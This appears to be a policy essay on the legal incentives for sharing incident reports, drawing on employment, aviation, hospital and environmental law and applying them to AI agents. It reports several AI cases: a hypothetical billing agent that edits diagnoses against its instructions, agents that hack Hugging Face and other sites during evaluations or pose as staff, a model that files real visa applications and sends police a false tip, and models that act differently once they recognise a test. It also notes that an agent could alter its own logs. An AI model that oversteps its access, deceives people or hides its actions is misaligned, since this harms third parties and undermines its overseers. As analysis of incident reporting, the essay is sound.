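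The quality of shared information may affect reporting as much as legal protection does. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which compiles reviews by several departments' inspectors general, describes partners tired of the volume of indicators, many of which came with too little context to show whether they were still relevant. It also found that some companies still worried about antitrust law and regulatory consequences ten years after Congress had addressed both. Senior prosecutors could not recall any criminal prosecution that had used information shared under the Act as evidence. Companies evidently kept fearing some risks after the law had removed them, much as employers did under reference immunity statutes.

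#### Two lapses

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and failed to renew it in time in 2025. The protections lapsed on 30 September 2025, returned about six weeks later, and lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026. The Act is now due to expire on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act by ten years and the Senate version would not.

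The first lapse of CISA 2015 was a rough natural experiment. If companies share mainly because the law protects them, sharing should have fallen when the protection disappeared. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, Errol Weiss, security chief of the health sector's threat-sharing group Health-ISAC, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members. Members became less willing to share with the federal government, however. Weiss also saw less information coming from federal agencies and attributed this partly to staff cuts, so the lapse was not the only change.

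CyberScoop's *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, an opinion article published during the lapse, said that the number of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. Its author, who works for a security company, cited preliminary data from industry groups and federal partners but did not identify it. Even if the figure is right, sharing had already fallen further while the Act was in force, when a single large contributor left. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the law made permanent, found that sharing slowed but did not collapse, and that companies consulted lawyers more often before sharing.

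What happened during a six-week lapse probably understates the protections' effect, because companies already had sharing agreements and working relationships, and could hope that Congress would restore the protections retroactively. Congress did so in February 2026, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* on the law firm blog Wiley Connect. The law may do more to help sharing begin. Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition recalled that before 2015 sharing groups often spent months, and occasionally years, debating antitrust agreements and privacy rules (Friedman, 2025, *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015*). Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change since the original expiry, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new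 organisations from starting (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). All these people favour renewal, so their reports of little change are more persuasive than their warnings.

The Act is less useful for incident histories than its list of protections suggests. A malicious web address reveals very little about the victim of an attack, but an account of an incident reveals what the victim did wrong. Weiss told Infosecurity Magazine that he wanted explicit protection for incident information, because companies' lawyers worry that plaintiffs in a class action could use it against the companies. Hospital A's account of the billing agent would raise the same worry. It's also unclear whether the Act would cover that account, because the agent had used a login that the hospital gave it.

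### Privileged reports in hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 limits the use of incident reports as evidence. A hospital can send an account of an error to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects reports from many hospitals, looks for patterns and returns advice. The Act calls this material "patient safety work product". With narrow exceptions, opponents in a lawsuit cannot obtain it through discovery or use it in court, and it is exempt from public-records laws. Patients can still sue over injuries, and regulators keep their powers.

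In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general reported that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This shows that many hospitals will join a voluntary scheme that offers privilege, although a rule under the Affordable Care Act had given larger hospitals a separate reason to join. These figures don't show how many more errors hospitals reported because of the privilege, since there is no figure for what they would have reported without the Act that created it.

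The inspector general also found that uncertainty about the privilege was a problem for hospitals. The uncertainty arises because state laws often require hospitals to keep or file records of serious errors, while the federal privilege does not cover records that exist separately from the patient safety system. Judges have had to decide whether the privilege covers a state-required record that a hospital puts into the protected system.

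In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who had died after spinal surgery asked for a nurse's report on the event. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover incident reports that state rules required the hospital to create. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court narrowed that ruling by letting hospitals keep such information in the protected system if they met their duties to the state. If a hospital had not met them, a judge could extract the required information.

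Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Voters had amended the state constitution to give patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". The hospital handed over the reports it had filed with the state but withheld others kept in its patient safety system. The court held that the withheld records were not privileged, because state law required them too, and that the federal Act did not override the patients' right. An Illinois appeals court upheld the privilege in *Daley v. Teruel* (2018), so how far a hospital can rely on the privilege depends partly on which state the hospital is in.

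A hospital therefore risks losing the protection if it uses one document both to meet a legal duty and to learn from a mistake. It is safer to write a factual record for the state and keep the analysis separate, but this takes more work and more legal advice.

### Leniency for polluters

Environmental law has provided the most direct test of Kaplow and Shavell's argument. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. The EPA waives the whole punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, and three quarters of it otherwise. It can still recover whatever money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and those that a permit or court order already required the company to look for.

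*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico, compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations tended to be less serious, often failures to file reports or keep records. Companies may have disclosed paperwork errors and hidden more serious violations. Internal audits may also be better at finding missing forms than leaks. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, but either way a count of disclosures would exaggerate what the policy achieved.

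*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently experienced inspections or other enforcement, or if they had legal immunity for what they disclosed. The model predicts this, since an inspection raises a company's estimate of its chance of being caught. Inspectors also tend to visit places with more problems, which would have more to disclose, so fear of being caught may not explain all of the association with enforcement. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that regulators can replace enforcement with leniency.

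Toffel and Short's later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), was more encouraging. It found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less. The policy may therefore have identified companies that were serious about policing themselves, even if most of the violations they disclosed were minor.

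Leniency has had a larger effect on companies that fix prices together. In 1993 the US Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each member knew that any of the others could confess first, so the offer itself made detection more likely. In the billing-code case, Hospital A has no partner that could confess first, although the developer may have logs of what the agent did.

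### Apologies and unwritten reports

Most American states have apology laws, which prevent patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in a malpractice suit. Some also protect admissions of fault. Legislators hoped that doctors would speak more openly and that patients who heard an apology would be less inclined to sue.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used claims data from a national malpractice insurer to compare doctors in states with and without laws that stop patients from quoting a doctor's apology in court. For doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. For surgeons, they made no substantial difference. The likely reason is that an apology can alert patients to a mistake they would not otherwise have noticed, whereas surgical errors are often obvious. Once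 alerted, a patient can hire a lawyer and look for other evidence.

The study measured claims, not apologies, so it doesn't show whether doctors became more candid. If they did, lawsuits may have increased partly because more injured patients learned the truth, which is good for those patients but makes it harder to persuade doctors that candour is safe. The University of Michigan's hospitals went further by admitting errors and offering compensation, and claims fell after they adopted that policy. This before-and-after comparison covers only one institution, but it suggests that what a hospital does after disclosing an error matters more than whether the disclosure is admissible in court.

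Doubts about a privilege can also keep people from writing things down, as they did with the cyberattack lawyers whom Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed. The decision that first raised those doubts, *In re Capital One* (2020), is a particular problem for anyone who wants to share incident histories. The bank argued that a report on its data breach was privileged because its lawyers had commissioned it for litigation. The court ordered the bank to hand over the report, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway. The court based this partly on the fact that the bank had given the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

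The more widely a company used a report to fix its problems, the less the report looked like a legal document. That gave lawyers a reason to restrict the circulation of reports as well as the writing of them. A privilege that depends on keeping a document mostly among lawyers will tend to have this effect even when it works as intended.

### What victims lose

Privilege can also harm people injured in an incident. A patient suing hospital A needs to know how the agent came to rewrite a diagnosis, and the hospital's investigation is probably the best account. If the law lets the hospital share that account with hospital B but not with the patient, staff at hospital B will know more about the injury than the patient does.

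The usual answer is that a well-drafted privilege protects the report but not the underlying facts. The US Supreme Court made this distinction for communications between lawyers and their clients in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), and the patient safety act makes a similar one by excluding medical records and other original documents from its privilege. Hospital A would still have to produce the patient's chart, the log of edits, its contract with the developer and the agent's instructions. The patient's lawyer could question the clerk under oath about what she saw. The hospital could withhold only what it prepared for the safety scheme, such as its analysis of why nobody had restricted the login.

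This works less well when the facts are recorded nowhere else. If the agent's logs are deleted after thirty days, the hospital's report may be the only record of what the agent did, and a privilege for the report would then conceal the facts too. It also depends on patients knowing they have something to look for and being able to afford an expert to reconstruct what the hospital has already worked out.

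How much a privilege harms victims depends on whether the report would exist without it. If the alternative is a phone call that leaves no record, as Schwarcz and colleagues found in many breaches, the patient loses little. But the patient loses good evidence, and nobody learns anything extra, if the hospital would have written the report anyway, as the judge thought Capital One would have. No study seems to have measured how many reports fall into each group.

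The aviation system largely avoids this conflict because its protection does not cover accidents. When people have been hurt, investigators and courts can pursue the facts as usual. NASA's protected reports mostly concern events in which nobody was injured, so keeping a pilot's name secret rarely deprives anyone of a claim.

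## How far does an AI system resemble a departing employee?

Hospital A gains as little from warning hospital B about a billing agent as from warning it about a dishonest clerk, so the employment evidence explains fairly well why it stays silent. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because the clerk is one person, while the agent is a combination of parts that many hospitals may run at once and that its developer can change overnight. If hospital A does speak, any objection is likely to come from a company with lawyers and a signed contract.

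### What the record should attach to

A claims clerk dismissed by a hospital can work at only one or two other places at a time, but after the hospital switches off an AI agent, copies of it may still be processing claims at a hundred other hospitals. A warning about the agent could therefore help far more organisations than a warning about the clerk.

It is harder to say what the copies have in common. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) argues that an agent's capability comes from its scaffolding as much as from its model. Ansari also distinguishes between the developer, the deployer, the user and whoever adapts the model or builds a scaffold around it. A fault in the billing agent could come from any of these parties. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that trouble can also arise from how components interact, even when each one works as expected.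 That is a further reason not to file a history only under the model's name, since the model may work well elsewhere.

The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, faced a similar choice with the terms of use of AI tools. It classifies "the exact combination of tool, tier, access path, and feature" instead of the whole product. That would be too narrow for incident histories, because hospital B's installation will rarely match hospital A's exactly, so a search would find nothing. A reasonable compromise is to attach each entry to a product release and list the model, tools and connections as separate searchable fields. Hospital B could then look up the billing agent, and the buyer of a different product could look up the model that both products use.

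All of this depends on somebody knowing which system acted. Hospital A knows because it bought the agent, but an outside victim may not. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the attack. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that lawmakers require more reliable attribution of agents.

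Attribution can also fail inside an organisation. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording whether an agent acted under a user's identity or its own, and who delegated the task to it. If the billing agent had used the clerk's login, hospital A's edit log would have shown the clerk changing the diagnoses, and the hospital might have dismissed him for it.

### Updates that cure and updates that harm

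An employer can be sure that a clerk who applies for a job is the person his last employer dismissed, even if he has changed since. A buyer of software can't be sure that it is the same software an earlier customer used, even when the name is the same. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement for business customers, OpenAI may update its services periodically and promises notice only of updates that materially reduce what the services can do. AIAL, an AI accountability lab in Dublin, compared the consumer terms of six providers and found that all six could change the service without notice.

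An update can introduce a fault. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give two examples from chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that the cause may have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. The next month, somebody modified the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, which began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A history that tracked only model versions could have missed the change to Grok's instructions.

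An update can also fix a fault, but that is hard to verify. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project that had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and ran several models through it. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were also more likely to recognise the exercise as a test, so the Institute could not tell how much of the decline came from the models being safer and how much from their being better at spotting tests. Successive OpenAI models attacked more often.

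If a developer still has the old version of an AI system and can reproduce its surroundings, it can roughly recreate an incident and see what the system does with different instructions. This is a real advantage over employment, since an employer can't do the same with a clerk dismissed for falsifying records. But the Institute's results show why an entry reading "fixed in the next release" isn't enough. Hospital B would want to know what the developer changed, who tested it, and whether the test resembled real work closely enough that the agent would not treat it differently. Several months of ordinary use at hospitals that kept the agent would be even better evidence.

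### A developer with a contract

If the developer objected to hospital A's account of the agent, it could sue for product disparagement, a claim over false statements about the quality of goods or services. American courts generally require the developer to prove that the statement was false, that the speaker knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that the developer lost money as a result. This is usually harder to prove than defamation of a clerk. If hospital A also accused the developer of hiding the fault, ordinary defamation law would apply, because the hospital would be attacking the developer's honesty.

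Such a claim can take years to defeat. The loudspeaker maker Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a 1970 review. The publisher won, but the case lasted until the Supreme Court ruled in 1984.

Hospital A's lawyers may worry more about the contract, because even a true warning could breach its confidentiality terms. OpenAI's agreement forbids a party that receives the other's confidential information to share it with third parties, unless the information is already public or the party already had it or developed it independently. Hospital A could argue that what its staff saw in its own patients' records was never the developer's information. It would have a weaker argument for passing on the developer's explanation of the fault. It could not share the developer's security audit, which the agreement expressly makes confidential.

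A customer may disclose confidential information if the law requires it, so the clause would permit a legally required report but not a voluntary warning to hospital B. The agreement normally rules out claims for lost profits, but allows them for breaches of confidentiality. It also limits most claims to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. That limit does not apply to wilful misconduct, and a developer could argue that a deliberate warning was wilful misconduct.

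The same agreement bars "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. A phone call to hospital B probably isn't a public statement, but an entry in a public archive might be. The clause listing the provisions that outlast the contract mentions neither confidentiality nor publicity, so hospital A may be freer to speak once it has cancelled, at least about matters not covered by obligations it already had. By contrast, the school's promise of silence about the teacher who resigned quietly began when he left.

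Some terms also restrict publication of test results. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which Luma AI, a maker of video-generation software, forbids users to "publish benchmarks or performance information" about its services. If the billing agent's terms included such a clause, its developer could argue that a count of altered diagnoses was performance information. By ConductAtlas's reading of the terms for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a customer who publishes a benchmark of AWS services allows AWS to test that customer's products and publish the results. This condition is unlikely to deter a hospital, though it might deter a software company.

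These terms show what a cautious lawyer would worry about, but not how often developers enforce them. Clauses that nobody enforces can still silence people who read them. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, discuss making problematic terms void and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Penalties would address the silencing effect more directly, because a void clause can stay in a contract and still discourage customers who don't know it is void.

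### Who can see the pattern

Each of a clerk's old employers saw only part of his career, but the developer of the billing agent may already receive complaints and data from every hospital that uses it. The developer can also change every copy at once. If it promptly fixed the fault that hospital A reported, hospital B would not need a warning from A. This is a good reason to think that warnings between deployers matter less for AI systems than for employees.

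Rare faults make the developer's wider view especially valuable. In the British security test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs. Anyone who had run the test only once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. (The test gave the model internet access and switched off its usual security safeguards, so this rate can't be applied to ordinary use.)

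Suppose that the billing agent alters a diagnosis in one claim in 500, and that a small clinic gives it 50 claims a month. The clinic's chance of having no case in a given month is

(499/500)^50 ≈ 0.90.

The clinic would probably conclude that the agent was safe. A hundred such clinics would together have about ten cases a month, enough for the developer to notice a pattern if it had the data and recognised the cases.

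The AI's developer may not have the data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers arrangements that stored nothing by default. Under its agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, unless the law requires otherwise or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. Hospital A might therefore trigger the deletion of the best evidence of what went wrong by cancelling its contract.

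A developer can also overlook an incident in data it already has. Anthropic searched transcripts of its own security tests for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and its first search missed an incident that it found weeks later. The billing agent would be harder to catch, because its logs would show a rejected claim, an edit and an accepted claim, which would look like success to anyone who didn't know the patient and so couldn't tell that the new diagnosis was false.

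The developer and the hospital each know something the other needs, and contracts help the developer get information from the hospital. For example, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon to answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about compliance with its usage policy. This term doesn't help customers learn from one another. Warnings between deployers remain most useful before the developer has produced a fix, and when the fault lies in how hospitals set up the agent, which a fix to the model may not change.

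### People in the logs

A dismissed employee's livelihood is at stake, so several of the employment schemes require the employee's consent or let them dispute an entry. An AI agent has no privacy claim, and nobody needs its consent. Its developer should still be able to reply, because a false entry could reduce the developer's sales and lead hospitals to reject a good product. But the developer has many customers and its own evidence, so a single mistaken entry is less likely to ruin it than to end a nurse's career.

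The logs are different because they contain patients' diagnoses and the names of staff. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish what an organisation needs to keep to reconstruct an incident from what it should disclose. They note that reports have to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and suggest that standardised reports use broad categories instead of narrative, so that each category contains enough reports that none can be singled out. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in the report and keep complete ones for investigators.

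Broad categories would leave out much of what hospital B needs. "Unauthorised change to data" could describe either a rewritten diagnosis or a corrected postcode. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing an incident and for court. Another deployer needs more detail than the public about permissions and events but does not need a patient's name, so none of these levels quite fits.

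### What hospital B needs to read

Ezell and colleagues' list of what a report should contain, like that of Pustozerova and colleagues, is meant to help investigators explain an event. A buyer also needs to judge how often such events happen, which requires a measure of how much the agent was in use. With invented details, an entry on the billing agent might look like this:

| Field | What hospital A records | What hospital B can judge |
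|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, with its model and tool versions | Whether it is buying the same release |
| Configuration | Instructions forbade edits; no person approved resubmissions | Whether its own arrangements are similar |
| Permissions | Login allowed edits, which the task did not need | Which access to remove |
| Logs | Redacted sequence of rejection, edit and resubmission | Whether the evidence supports the account |
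| Trigger | An insurer rejected a batch of claims over diagnoses | Whether its own work will produce the same situation |
| Cause | Edit access contributed; why the agent broke its instructions is unknown | What might prevent a repeat |
| Remedy | Hospital A stopped using it; the developer has issued release 4.3 | Whether the fault may still be present |
| Volume of use | 40 altered records in 20,000 claims, all with edit access | Roughly how often to expect it |

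An AI system's configuration and permissions can differ in practice from what is on paper. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the tools an agent could use separately from those it did use, and the autonomy its designers intended separately from the autonomy it had at the time. If hospital A's rules required a clerk to approve every resubmission, but the clerk approved them in batches without reading them, hospital B would be wrong to rely on the same rule.

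The cause will often be the least certain field. Ezell and colleagues divide causes into features of the system, such as its training and scaffold; the context, such as the task and the available tools; and errors in how the agent observes, interprets, decides or acts. At hospital A, the unnecessary edit access was part of the context, and the agent made an error of decision when it chose to accept the claims rather than follow the ban on edits. Why it made that choice may depend on training that the hospital knows nothing about. Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. But hospital B can remove the edit access without knowing why the agent misused it.

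Much of this evidence disappears unless somebody decides in advance to keep it. Under the EU's AI Act, companies keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. GovAI wants lawmakers to specify what data developers of the most advanced models must preserve. According to TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, over 120 organisations back a proposal called SAFE, which lists nine kinds of evidence to preserve after a reportable event, including permissions and human approvals. The logs should also be stored where the agent cannot change them, since Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent could alter them to conceal what it did.

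Volume of use is easy to misread when it combines different conditions. Hospital A's figures give a rate of one altered record in 500 claims. Suppose another hospital ran 15,000 claims through the same release with read-only access and had no altered records. Pooling the two gives 40 cases in 35,000 claims, or one in 875, which understates the risk for hospitals that allow edits and overstates it for those that don't. Organisations therefore have to break the count down by the conditions that affect the risk, though these may become clear only after several incidents.

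### Which employment lessons carry over

The evidence on incentives applies to AI with little change. Legal protection alone gives hospital A no reason to speak about an agent either. Organisations are also likely to avoid creating a record when they control what triggers it, as some hospitals did by keeping doctors' suspensions too short to require a report. A developer could withdraw a troubled agent and sell its successor under another name, and a deployer could describe an incident as a configuration problem. Routine reporting, as in aviation, would make such avoidance harder, and it should be cheaper for software, which can log its own version, permissions and actions automatically.

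Fear of defamation explains less of the silence about AI systems than about departing employees, because disparagement claims are harder to win. Contracts probably matter more. A law modelled on the reference immunity statutes would therefore miss much of hospital A's legal problem if it left confidentiality clauses in force. The risk of ruining somebody's livelihood is also a weaker objection to sharing, although patients and staff still need protection.

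The FAA keeps a pilot's records for life because the pilot remains the same person. That reasoning does not apply to an AI system, since an incident in a release that nobody uses any more may have little bearing on what hospital B is buying. Deleting the old entry would still be a mistake, because it would hide a fault that keeps returning. It would be better to keep each entry under its own release and link the releases, including any that the developer has renamed. If releases 4.1 and 4.2 both altered diagnoses after the developer had announced a fix, hospital B would have good reason to give release 4.3 a read-only login.

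## What has followed when AI companies disclosed incidents?

In 2026 several AI developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers or misused their websites. Politicians and regulators asked questions and issued warnings, some of the victims complained about late notice, and a few people praised the companies for their openness. As of early December, these disclosures appear to have led to no fines or court judgments. But most of the companies, unlike hospital A, could expect somebody else to reveal the event if they kept quiet.

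### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face itself found the July attack on its systems and published an account before anyone knew whose agent was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had told law enforcement.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified itself as the source and explained that its models had been looking for the solutions to an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had noticed the activity, but did not say when. Reuters reported that OpenAI took several days to connect its agent with the attack, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

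OpenAI's announcement quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, who was grateful for the collaboration. The news article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared OpenAI's account unfavourably with Hugging Face's.

A fuller account, published on 26 August, showed that the incident was much more serious than the July announcement had suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The two groups found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*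 (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and broken into OpenAI's internal systems.

Other developers soon made disclosures too. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic referred to OpenAI's disclosure and encouraged other developers to search their own records. By early August, public disclosures had implicated models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*, warns against treating these as one failure repeated four times, because the causes differed. A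 company probably finds it easier to admit an incident once a competitor has admitted a worse one, though only Anthropic's post gives direct reason to think that OpenAI's disclosure had this effect.

### Visa applications and a false tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described behaviour that the company considered much less serious. In one case, which Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found and submitted the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).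 The department processed none of them.

In another case, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, posing as a person who might know something. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites local reporting that the tip arrived on 18 July. *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police on 7 October, two days before publishing. The police publicly criticised the delay.

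Nearly twelve weeks passed between the tip and the notice, and for at least nine of them Anthropic had not found the tip in its own records. A rule requiring immediate notice would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most, and shortening it further would have required Anthropic to search its records sooner.

In another case, the delay came after OpenAI had discovered the incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI found one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A company might prefer to wait because early findings can be far from complete, as they were in the Hugging Face case.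 But the victim needs to know early, even if the notice has to say that the details may change.

Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report, partly at their request, and left out details that could expose weaknesses in their systems. But Philadelphia's police identified themselves in a statement the same day, and a State Department spokesman discussed the visa applications. Removing names may not hide who was involved when an incident is unusual enough to make the news.

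### Two accounts of one incident

The third case involved two much smaller organisations. Trajectory Labs tests AI models, and Epoch AI is a research group that publishes data on AI progress. According to Neely's *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026), Trajectory gave some agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's website for answers that did not exist, probed the site for weaknesses and posed as Epoch staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents accessed no private data.

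Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, though no regulator had required them to. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that companies testing AI models get consent beforehand, monitor the test as it runs and report fully afterwards.

Neely praises both organisations and says each was open because it was certain the other would publish. That is plausible, but it is an outsider's interpretation, and Neely concedes that both also had reputations to protect. A firm that sells safety testing might well want customers to see it handle a mistake honestly.

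### What governments and others did

On 10 August, eleven days after Anthropic's first disclosure, members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the company with questions about the security tests (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not answered a question about whether anyone at the company or its testing partner had noticed anything odd before 23 July. The letter also pointed to OpenAI's full technical report, so one developer's openness had become a standard for judging another. The lawmakers gave Anthropic some credit for agreeing to an independent review by METR.

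The White House responded to the October disclosures within days. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the visa applications had prompted the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force. The task force told AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that its leaders warned the same week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". A demand like this was probably coming anyway. President Trump had set up the task force before Anthropic published, and AI executives had signed a White House accord on controls and audits in September. The demand also applied to every developer, including those that had disclosed nothing.

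The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, among other things. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC had opened the investigation in the summer, so the October disclosures cannot have caused it, though the July disclosures may have contributed.

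OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission would probably not have ignored the attack if OpenAI had sent no report, because the attack was serious and already public, though the planned investigations look like a poor reward for reporting.

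On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five developers to stop them from building more advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit cites company leaders' own warnings about the technology, so the plaintiffs are using the companies' frankness against them. But the warnings they quote are general, and the plaintiffs are not suing as victims of a particular incident.

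In a filing for its planned stock listing, Anthropic also warned investors that government bodies might single it out (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). It attributed this risk to its political engagement and public statements on AI policy, not to its incident reports. Its feud with the administration began before the incidents became public. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that developers might tell the government less about vulnerabilities because Anthropic's transparency seemed to have backfired. Anthropic and others later made several disclosures, but it is impossible to tell whether they would have made more in a friendlier climate.

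### McGregor's argument about lawsuits

In June, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, McGregor attributed companies' silence to product liability, the law under which people sue over injuries from defective products. McGregor points out that a plaintiff has to establish a harm and that an incident record describes one, so a company's own records could help someone sue it. Courts have also begun to treat software as a product. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar suits were pending. McGregor concludes that the companies best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them.

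OpenAI's 37-page account of an attack by its own models, published in the following months, seems to contradict this. But the incidents that companies disclosed in those months were embarrassing events that had injured few people, if any, and most were not the kind that lead to product liability suits. Anthropic said its October cases had "minimal real-world impact". Fischer and Presta observe that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, and that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted without instructions.

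This pattern is consistent with McGregor's argument. He distinguishes records of harm from records of security problems, and recommends that governments start with security because companies and governments have long experience of sharing security records. None of the disclosures in these cases was as strong a counterexample as a developer volunteering an internal account of how its chatbot had contributed to a customer's suicide, which is the sort of allegation that McGregor sees driving the law.

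The disclosures do give some support to McGregor's view that candour supplies ammunition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that a misconfiguration had connected the company's security tests to the open internet, while the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation. In November, Thallam's *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) argued that years-old security standards would have prevented such failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. A lawyer alleging negligence would make much the same argument, and would also ask who had noticed what before 23 July, a question Anthropic left unanswered.

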